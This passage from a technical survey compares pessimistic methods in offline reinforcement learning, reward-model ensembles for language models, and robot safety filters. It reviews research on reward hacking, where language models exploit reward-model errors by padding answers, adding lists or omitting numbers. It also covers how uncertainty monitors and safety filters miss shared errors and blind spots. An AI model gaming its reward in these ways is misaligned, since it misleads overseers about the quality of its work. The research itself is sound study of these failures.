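*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did better still by combining a penalty with even longer rollouts, which simulate whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Its model can take a state and a sequence of actions and directly predict the state several steps later, which gives errors fewer chances to build up than predicting one step at a time. It makes several predictions of each state, starting from different earlier states, and uses their disagreement as its uncertainty score. On Hopper's medium data, this score had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's true error, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary ensemble.

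With a penalty based on this score, ADM-v2 averaged 87.6 on D4RL and 79.0 on NeoRL. It scored 107.6 on Hopper's medium data, where NEUBAY without a penalty had performed poorly. Long rollouts can therefore also help a pessimistic agent.

However, a penalty alone does not make long rollouts safe. When Lin and colleagues ran MOPO with rollouts lasting whole episodes, its average score fell from 70.3 to 36.5, and its score on HalfCheetah's medium data fell from 73.0 to −1.0. MOPO's dynamics model is too inaccurate over that many steps. ADM-v2 has a more accurate model, and NEUBAY stops the rollout when its networks' predictions diverge too much. The two methods differ in too many ways for their scores to show whether the penalty is worth having.

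### Data quality and learning after deployment

A heavy penalty reduced performance both in the bandit and on D4RL, which fits the finding of Xiao and colleagues that pessimism does well when the data already contain good behaviour. A designer may be able to judge from the recorded rewards whether the data meet that condition. It is harder to tell from the recordings whether some untried behaviour would be much better, in which case a cautious policy could miss a large improvement.

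Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism has another drawback when the agent will go on learning. If offline training leaves an action with almost no probability, the agent will rarely try it later and may never learn that it was good. This is a position paper without experiments of its own, and three of its four authors also worked on NEUBAY. Ni, Jain and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, and that it suits a high-stakes system whose policy will not change after deployment. They also describe overestimation, which returns when designers relax the pessimism, as a major unsolved problem for their approach.

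D4RL's running and hopping tasks hardly test whether an agent can learn after deployment. Removing the policy's memory lowered NEUBAY's average score on them only from 80.1 to 75.8. All of that loss came from Hopper's medium-replay data, where the score dropped from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other eleven datasets, the version without memory did slightly better, averaging 78.4 against 77.4, so adapting during an episode, as the agent does in the bandit, explains little of NEUBAY's success on these tasks. In the mazes, where the agent must learn the layout as it goes, removing the memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

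Ni and colleagues propose evaluating agents over several consecutive episodes and letting them remember earlier ones. The return lost to exploring would then be a smaller share of the total. In the bandit, ten trial pulls of an arm that almost never gives a reward reduce the agent's return by about 10% over one episode of 100 pulls, but by only about 1% over ten episodes.

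## Worst-case and variance-penalized reward models for language models

Each word a language model writes is added to the text so far, so no learned prediction of the next state is involved that it could exploit. But developers often train it on rewards predicted by another network, and it can exploit errors in those predictions. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) combined the scores of five such networks. Using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented exploitation, provided there was also a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained ensembles on human judgements and found errors that all the members shared, which neither rule can correct.

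### How a language model exploits a reward model

Developers usually begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, people choose the better answer in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score. Training assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))),

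where r is the score. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance.

The scores have two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward then usually includes a drift penalty:

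r(y) − w·log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the current and the original language model give answer y, and w is the penalty's weight. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely, its reward falls by 4.6w.

Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Early on, higher scores mostly mean better answers. As the search continues, more of the gain in score comes from the reward model's errors, until true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. It is a form of model exploitation in which the error is in the predicted reward rather than the predicted next state. Since the reward model scores only finished answers, choosing an answer resembles the single choice among four actions in the first section.

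### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn the scores R₁, …, R_k of k reward models into one reward. The first is their mean, R̄. The second is the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization. The third subtracts a variance penalty from the mean:

R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)².

The last two rules often agree when scores are roughly normally distributed, because widely spread scores then have a minimum well below their mean, as with ensembles of value networks. The rules can disagree sharply when a single score is unusual. The table shows three answers scored by five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

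| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One high outlier | 2, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 3.6 | 2 | −1.52 |
| Full agreement | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One low outlier | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.92 |

The minimum and the variance penalty rank the three answers in opposite orders. The first answer ranks highest under the minimum, with a value of 2, because its score of 10 has no effect. Under the variance penalty, the 10 counts against the answer and lowers its value to −1.52, below all five of its scores. The variance penalty therefore ranks it last, even though all five reward models score it above the second answer.

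A single low score has the opposite effect. It sets the minimum, however high the other four scores are, but under the variance penalty it lowers the third answer's score by only 1.28 points. The minimum ranks that answer last, which is right if the 0 reflects a serious mistake in the answer. The variance penalty gives a better ranking if the answer is good and the 0 is an error.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from the softened worst case that also connects soft penalties to robust decision processes:

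−α log( (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−Rᵢ/α) ).

A very large α gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2α) approximates the full formula, and is exact only if the scores are normally distributed. For the three answers in the table, the full formula with α = 1 gives 2.22, 1 and 1.54. Its result is never below the lowest score, and if every model scores one answer above another, the formula does too.

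Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate from a few scores than the variance is. With five models, the variance estimate already has a relative error of about 71%.

The minimum also requires scores on a common scale. Preference training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all of them. If one model's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', it may always supply the minimum, leaving the other four with no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair near zero. The mean does not have this problem when ranking answers to a single prompt, because the constants shift every answer's mean equally.

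### Selection, reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a cheaper substitute for human judges in measuring true quality. This model labeled the better of two answers for each of 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained five smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main tests, on those labels. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters.

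The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles improved final quality over an average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum or a variance penalty produced no overoptimization, but using its mean produced some when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization over 3,000 training steps but did not eliminate it. Adding a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality significantly. A drift penalty does not depend on whether the reward models disagree, so it can restrain the language model even where they share an error. With an ensemble, the penalty can be small, so the language model can still change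 a lot where the reward models agree.

With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models rose about 2.5-fold when training used their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore steered the language model away from answers on which the reward models disagreed, but it did not protect against answers that all five overrate.

A range of λ values worked well, and four reward models did about as well as five. But all the labels came from another neural network, whose judgements may be easier for smaller networks to imitate than people's.

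### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, summarizing news articles, the reward models scored whether a summary was consistent with its source. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

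The reward models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 summaries, two models with separate pretraining chose the same one only 40% of the time, and two with shared pretraining did so 57% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring answer depends on extreme scores, which an average accuracy test barely measures.

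The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble has five members. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted one standard deviation instead of using the variance penalty.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
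| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Ensembles helped, and separate pretraining helped more, but the worst-case and variance-penalized rules did slightly worse than the mean. They slightly beat the mean only on the summaries with the smallest reward models, perhaps because those models' individual errors were larger. When errors are mostly independent, averaging five scores cancels some of them, and using only the lowest score loses that benefit.

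Reinforcement learning moved the language model further from its starting point, and ensembles did not stop it from learning some bad habits:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training with the ensemble about half did.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contradict the source.

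The ensembles in these tests averaged their members' rewards. Taking the minimum instead might have limited the lists somewhat, since only three of the five members, when used alone, raised the share of answers with lists to about half. It would probably have helped less with the summaries, because every member encouraged longer Reddit summaries and fewer numbers in news summaries.

Eisenstein and colleagues blame the weakness seen in the toy problem with two crescents, which is that the members of an ensemble may all extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. A shared error can also mislead the evaluation. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model, which had been trained on it.

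### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that without outside evidence or further assumptions, no calculation on several judges' scores can detect an error that all the judges share. This is the problem of actions C and E from the first section, but with several judges.

Afrin and Shihab also show that disagreement among judges measures the part of the error that averaging reduces. Suppose J judges share an error c, and each also makes an independent error u. The mean score then has error variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the expected variance among the judges is Var(u)·(J−1)/J.

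| Shared variance | Independent variance | Disagreement among 5 judges | Error variance of their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4.05 |

A variance penalty is 16 times larger in the first row, although the mean score is much more accurate there. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a bound that helps explain why averaging works. Under this bound, gains from training on a reward model carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the original language model's answers. Averaging brings them closer only to the extent that the errors differ between training runs.

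In one test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The four judges may be worth somewhat more than estimated, because Afrin and Shihab had to measure quality with another judge's scores, and they prove that noise in such a measure looks exactly like an error the judges share.

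They also compared the rules on grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and 44 of the problems got at least one correct answer. With five judges, the mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 13. The best single judge did so for 9. The test is too small to rank the three ensemble rules, but each failed to select a correct answer for most of the 44 problems that had one.

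### Using the training data to find unfamiliar answers

Dai, Chen and colleagues tested both the worst-case and variance-penalized rules as baselines in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), using ensembles of four reward models. The language model had 7 billion parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion defined true quality. Most of the baselines still overoptimized. The researchers write that ensemble members can all overrate an unfamiliar answer, and that such answers become more common as training goes on. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, who needed a drift penalty in addition to the ensemble to prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning.

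Dai and colleagues propose BSPO, which uses predicted tokens (words or parts of words) rather than disagreement. It trains the reward model to predict the next token in its training answers, as well as the score. If the language model chooses a token that this prediction rules out, BSPO gives that choice the lowest possible value. This resembles the in-dataset constraint for robots, which treats every unrecorded action as the worst case.

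The test for unsupported tokens identified unreliable scores fairly well. The reward model agreed with the true preference 75.9% of the time on answers made up only of supported tokens, and 58.1% of the time on the others. BSPO kept unsupported tokens rare and reached higher true quality than the baselines. But 58.1% is better than chance, so some of the answers with unsupported tokens were improvements that the rule discouraged. The rule also does not help when the reward model has learned a wrong preference from familiar answers.

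Taking the minimum over several reward models can use a different model for each answer, so it can be more pessimistic than any single model, just as an adversary can be when it switches world models between steps. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for the single worst reward function within a confidence region, and proves that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each answer separately. The method needs only one reward model because it estimates uncertainty from how far an answer's internal representation lies from those in the training data.

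### A minimum over language models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats b·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as an implicit reward, so an answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely. A larger b keeps the model closer to the original. DPO can also overoptimize. In tests by Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*), the trained model's answers improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse.

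PEPO divides the preference data into separate parts, trains a DPO-style model on each and takes the minimum of their implicit rewards. This makes an answer's probability proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it, apart from a correction for each prompt. If one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the minima are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. After rescaling, the second answer has a probability of 0.6, although neither model ranked it first.

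Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for problems with finitely many prompts and answers. Like the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration, it does not require the data to cover every possible policy. The proof does require a large ensemble. With one prompt, ten possible answers and a failure probability of 5%, it requires 27 models.

In practice, an ensemble of two or three models was enough. PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons against the original model when applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 87.2% when applied to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two other pessimistic versions of DPO won 70.7% and 82.8%. Larger ensembles did worse in two of the model families because each member had less training data. PEPO also generates answers more slowly and does not produce a single network that developers can train further.

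Training the models on separate data makes their random errors less alike, but it does not remove a bias that runs through all the data, such as a preference for longer answers.

### *Pessimism's Paradox*

Caution in one stage of training could make exploitation worse in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO at three values of the coefficient b. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the mean score of three reward models as the reward. They measured true performance as the share of correct final answers.

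To measure damage, they divide the predicted and true rewards by their respective starting values, then add up the difference between the two ratios over all the periods when the predicted reward's ratio is higher.

| DPO coefficient b | Damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

More conservative offline training was followed by more damage. But with only three settings, an unrelated quantity would increase in this order by chance one time in six, and the paper does not report how much results varied between repeated runs. The drift penalty in the second stage also depended on b, so it changed along with the offline training.

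The damage measure is questionable. The difference was negative for most of the training, so true performance had grown more, relative to its starting value, than the predicted reward had. In the run with the smallest b, the difference fell to about −3 million. A ratio that large suggests that one of the starting values was almost zero, in which case the totals may reflect the starting values more than reward hacking.

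Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a larger b makes the language model's answers less varied, which leads it into regions where the reward models disagree. The evidence for this is weak. The measured variety was almost the same in all three versions, and they prove in the appendix that variety should increase with b, which contradicts the explanation. A larger b also produced answers closer to the reward models' training data, although disagreement increased.

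The paper recommends keeping b below about 1.08, a threshold read from a three-parameter curve fitted to three points. It acknowledges that such a curve fits exactly by construction and that it tested only one family of models. The experiment also does not compare the minimum with the variance penalty, because all three versions trained on the mean score. It raises the possibility that a cautious first stage can make a later stage less safe, but establishing this would require repeated runs, more values of b and the same drift penalty in every second stage.

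## Robot safety filters that refuse uncertain actions

A safety filter checks each action before a robot takes it and substitutes a backup, such as braking, if the action looks unsafe. It runs on the real robot, whereas MOReL's halt state exists only in training. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced UNISafe, a filter that treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. UNISafe prevented most collapses when a robot arm played Jenga, but in a later test a simulated car crashed while the filter's uncertainty score stayed low. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured how often such filters refuse safe actions in a maze. Filters that accepted about 2% of hazardous actions refused 16% to 32% of safe ones, depending on how well their internal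 representation recorded an obstacle.

### How a filter decides

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews filters that rely on a known backup manoeuvre. A state is recoverable if starting the backup there would bring the robot, without an accident, to a place where it can remain safe. The filter accepts an action only if it would leave the robot in a recoverable state. If the robot starts in a recoverable state and these checks are correct, the backup is always available.

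A safety filter can be over-cautious even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose a car is about to drive over a railway crossing, and its backup is to brake. One common design, model predictive shielding, checks whether the car could drive on for one more step and then brake safely. Braking then would leave the car on the tracks, so the filter rejects the move, even though driving straight across would be safe. A method called gatekeeper also checks whether the car could brake later, and it allows the crossing because the car can stop on the far side.

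A robot that sees through cameras usually gets its predictions from a world model. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and a dynamics network predicts how those numbers change after each action.

### Uncertainty as a kind of failure

UNISafe gives every state a safety margin m(s), which is negative if the state counts as a failure. The margin is the smaller of two numbers. One comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures, such as a toppled tower. The other turns negative when the uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. UNISafe then uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to estimate

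V(s) = min{ m(s), max over actions of V(s′) }.

V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will encounter from s onward if it always picks the safest action. If V(s) is negative, the model predicts that the robot can no longer avoid a failure or an unfamiliar state. Computing V by working backwards from failures is called reachability analysis.

UNISafe values a path at its lowest margin, so a path with margins of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.9 is worth −0.1. This avoids a weakness of soft penalties, which let later rewards make up for a penalized step.

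UNISafe computes its uncertainty score from an ensemble of five to ten networks that each predict a distribution over the next latent representation. It measures the spread of the combined prediction and subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions. This mostly removes the randomness that every network predicts and leaves the disagreement between networks.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration. For Jenga, they held out 30 recordings and found, for each one, the score that 90% of its steps stayed below. The threshold is the 28th smallest of these 30 scores. For a new recording from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of its steps will exceed the threshold. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar behaviour but not missed hazards, because nobody has examples of unknown hazards to calibrate on.

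During operation, the filter allows an action if it leads to a state where V is high enough. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest V. If even that action has a score above the threshold, the robot stops and waits for a person. In the Jenga setup, the robot did not stop when the target block was a new colour, but it did when images differed much more from the training data.

### What UNISafe prevented

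Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. None of the 1,000 training recordings entered the forbidden zone, so the filter could detect it only through the uncertainty score. They also varied the threshold to see how much the calibration mattered.

| Threshold | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 85% | 96% |
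| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 98% | 43% |

The calibrated threshold was a good choice here. A stricter one caught almost no additional hazards but wrongly flagged twice as many safe states, and a looser one missed more than half of the hazards.

In another version, the car had to avoid an obstacle that most recordings steered around. A filter without the uncertainty rule misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. The difference disappeared once the data included 500 recordings of random driving, so the rule helped only where the data left gaps. The rule can also forbid good behaviour. Driving out of the training area was a safe way to avoid the obstacle, but the rule would have blocked it as unfamiliar, so Seo and colleagues turned the rule off there. To do this, they used the car's true position, which a designer working only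 from images would not have.

On a harder task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The unfiltered policy failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. A filter based only on labelled failures lowered this to 30%, and UNISafe lowered it to 20%. UNISafe replaced 38% of the policy's actions, and 8% of its trials ran out of time, up from 1%. A version whose score also included randomness failed in 18% of trials, but 28% ran out of time.

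The same task allows a rare comparison of a soft penalty with a hard rule. Seo and colleagues trained a policy offline with a penalty of λ = 0.5 on the same type of uncertainty score. It failed in 63% of trials, and in 95% when they varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe to this policy cut the failure rates to 26% and 36%. Successes rose from 36% to 41% on the ordinary task and from 5% to 41% on the varied one, and many of the remaining trials with the filter ran out of time. The filter clearly prevented failures that the penalty had allowed. However, they report only one value of λ, and the useful range can be narrow, so another value might have worked better. The filter also used its failure classifier, so the improvement was not due to the uncertainty rule alone.

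A test on a real robot arm replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that lacked the uncertainty rule. Because all the sequences had failed before, the test gives little evidence of how many good moves UNISafe would refuse.

Seo and colleagues state that their calibration covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, and that the filter as a whole has no guarantee. The filter assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state. The world model can be wrong even where the score is low, and the separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

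### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, produced such a case with a slippery patch on which a simulated car moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's score hardly changed when the car entered the patch and stayed below the threshold until the collision. The networks had been trained on plenty of recordings of a car in those positions, all at the old speed, so their predictions were wrong but still matched each other.

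A strict threshold on the uncertainty score can still keep an agent out of a blind spot if the states around it have high scores. But Cao and Bansal mapped the score over the whole area and found no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside of the blind spot, so there were no high-scoring states around it for a threshold to catch.

Uncertainty scores can also stay low while the model is wrong, even if the environment has not changed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used four simulated bodies to test the type of world model found in UNISafe. They had the model predict 50 steps, ran the same actions in the true simulator and compared the body's positions. When a rollout started in a familiar state, the error grew while the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. When it started in an unfamiliar state, the disagreement was high at first but soon fell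 to normal, although the error remained.

The likely reason is that the imagined rollouts drift back to familiar representations while the body's real state is different. The networks were trained on many transitions from those familiar representations, so their predictions agree. The model also overestimated rewards in these rollouts. UNISafe has some protection because its minimum retains a single high score from the start of a path, but it has none when the whole rollout looks familiar.

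### Measuring the error during operation

Cao and Bansal replace the disagreement between networks with a prediction error that the robot can observe. After each action, their filter measures this error as the distance between the representation the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new camera image.

The filter uses these errors to set a radius that should contain the next error about 80% of the time. It updates the radius using adaptive conformal inference. Each time an error exceeds the radius, the filter lowers its target miss rate by 4 percentage points, which widens the radius. Otherwise, it raises the target by 1 point. The two adjustments balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

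The filter then searches all representations within that radius of the predicted next state for the one with the lowest safety value. If this value is too low, the fallback takes over. Like the methods of Cohen and Hutter and of Rigter and colleagues, the filter plans against the worst plausible outcome, but its set of plausible outcomes grows and shrinks with the evidence. A cap on the radius, calibrated on earlier recordings, keeps the search away from representations that match no real scene. The filter starts with the radius at this cap and becomes less conservative as data arrive.

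On the slippery patch, the observed error jumped at once, the worst-case value fell, and the fallback steered the car away from the obstacle.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model with delayed images or a changed time step. Under these disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but its uncertainty score kept crossing the threshold, and the arm often stalled before finishing the task. The same kind of score had been too low to stop the car. Cao and Bansal's own filter had the highest success rate.

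They also compared four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When someone jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures. When the images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the other filters.

The new filter's guarantee is weak. With the simulated arm's settings, for at least 95% of trajectories, the error should exceed the radius in at most 30% + 17/T of the T steps, which is 47% for a 100-step trajectory. The guarantee also covers prediction errors, which may or may not lead to accidents. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive, because the filter can detect that the model is unreliable only after something has gone wrong. If the first large error causes the accident, only the filter's initial caution can help prevent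 it.

### Safe and unsafe cases that look the same

An observed error can still miss facts about the scene that the encoder discards, because both the predicted and the computed representation lack them and the distance between the two can be zero. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme example in which the model predicts every representation exactly and all of them look safe, while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that uses only the representation can detect this.

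A real robot can have the same problem because of its sensors. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Tilting the full bottle spills rice, but it looks the same as the empty one on camera until the rice comes out. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model at first put the probability of a spill below 20%. A model with a touch sensor in the gripper made that mistake only once in 50 trials.

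They then calibrated a filter on each model to let through about 12% of spills. In 50 tests with the full bottle, each filter let through 14%. With the empty bottle, the touch-sensing filter refused 40% of the pours and the camera-only filter refused 82%. The camera-only filter therefore accepted 14% of dangerous pours and 18% of harmless ones, about what one would expect if it could not tell them apart. Calibration made it safer only by making it refuse most pours of both kinds. For this filter, the two bottles are like actions C and E in the first section, which have the same predicted reward and uncertainty score.

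The backup can also fail when the filter lacks information. In another task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A filter trained only on ordinary images left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials. Another filter, whose model was also trained to predict thermal images, lifted the pan every time using only ordinary images as input. It often lifted the pan earlier than necessary because it could not measure the temperature.

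### The overlap theorem

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given representation. They take recorded actions, each labelled safe or hazardous by its outcome, and group them into cells of similar actions that the robot took in situations with similar representations. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous action.

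They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least this share of the safe actions. The filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, and because it makes one decision per cell, it also refuses all the safe actions there. The overlap is the number of those safe actions divided by the number of all safe actions. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly this share, so the bound cannot be improved.

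| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 |

In this example the overlap is 50%, because cells 2 and 3 both contain hazards. A filter that is allowed to miss one hazard in ten can accept cell 2 and refuse only 20% of the safe actions. Catching the last hazard therefore means refusing more extra safe actions than catching the other nine combined.

The theorem does not cover filters that can make different decisions within a cell, as most trained classifiers can. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, and would be zero if each recorded action had its own cell. It is useful for comparing representations divided in the same way. A limit that applies to every filter exists only where a safe and a hazardous case have exactly the same representation.

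### What fewer misses cost in the maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three representations in a U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. Each episode places a block at random, which is visible in the camera images but can't be inferred from the ball's position and speed. The backup action is to brake. An action is hazardous if it makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either immediately or while the ball brakes afterwards.

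- The planner's own representation comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The jointly trained representation comes from the same kind of model, with predicting the labels added to its training.
- The separate safety encoder learns only from the labels and leaves the planner's model unchanged.

With 100 groups of representations and nine groups of actions, the overlap was 96–97% for the planner's representation, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the safety encoder. Doubling the number of representation groups lowered the overlap to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%, respectively.

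Each filter they deployed is a classifier that does not use cells. It scores an action from its representation and refuses the action if the score is above a threshold. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 598 recorded hazards, so their guarantee limits missed hazards, whereas UNISafe's limits false alarms. The table gives the share of safe actions that each filter refused.

| Share of hazards the filter may accept | Planner's representation | Jointly trained | Safety encoder |
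|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |

At the loosest setting, the choice of representation makes little difference, because each filter is allowed to miss the hazards that are hardest to recognize. Stricter settings allow fewer misses. At 2%, the threshold is the 11th lowest score among the calibration hazards, and at 0.2% it is the lowest. If the representation omits the block, some hazards score as low as ordinary safe actions, and the threshold has to be low enough to catch them.

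Some refusals come from imperfect classifiers rather than missing information. A classifier that received the exact state from the simulator, including the block's position, still refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% setting, more than the classifier that used the safety encoder. Better classifiers might therefore do well even on the planner's representation.

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter at the 2% setting. The goal and stop columns cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the contact columns cover all 150.

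| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Touched a wall | Touched the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's representation | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. It also reached more goals than with the two more restrictive filters, but touched walls more often. A filter using the planner's representation refused 30% of random safe actions and stopped 61% of the episodes. If the planner has to get through one passage, a filter that keeps refusing actions there can block the whole route.

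### A 2% average with a 15% blind spot

The filter on the planner's representation met its target, accepting 1.8% of all hazards in the test, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The jointly trained filter accepted 11.6% of block hazards, and the filter with the safety encoder accepted 2.9%. The guarantee applies to the average rate across all hazards, so a filter can meet it by recognizing nearly all wall hazards while missing many that involve the block. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 hazards involve the block, missing 15 of those and 5 of the other 900 gives an overall rate of 2%.

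To confirm that the representation omitted the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. That difference made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's representation gave both scenes the same answer in every pair. In 484 pairs it refused the action even in the safe scene, and in 116 it accepted the action even in the hazardous one. The jointly trained filter told the scenes apart in 10% of pairs, and the filter with the safety encoder did so in 86%.

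The cause resembles feature collapse, in which a network maps novel inputs next to familiar ones. The encoder received images of the block, but it was trained to predict its own next representation, which it could do without recording the block. A stricter threshold can only make the filter refuse more pairs in which it cannot tell the scenes apart, because tightening the threshold does not restore the missing information.

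### From random actions to planned ones

Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on hazards caused by random actions. The 2% limit holds for new hazards that arise in the same way, but a planner chooses its actions, so it may encounter a different mix of hazards. In the example with 1,000 hazards, the filter missed 15% of the block hazards and about 0.6% of the rest. If half of a planner's hazards involved the block, the same filter would miss about 8% overall.

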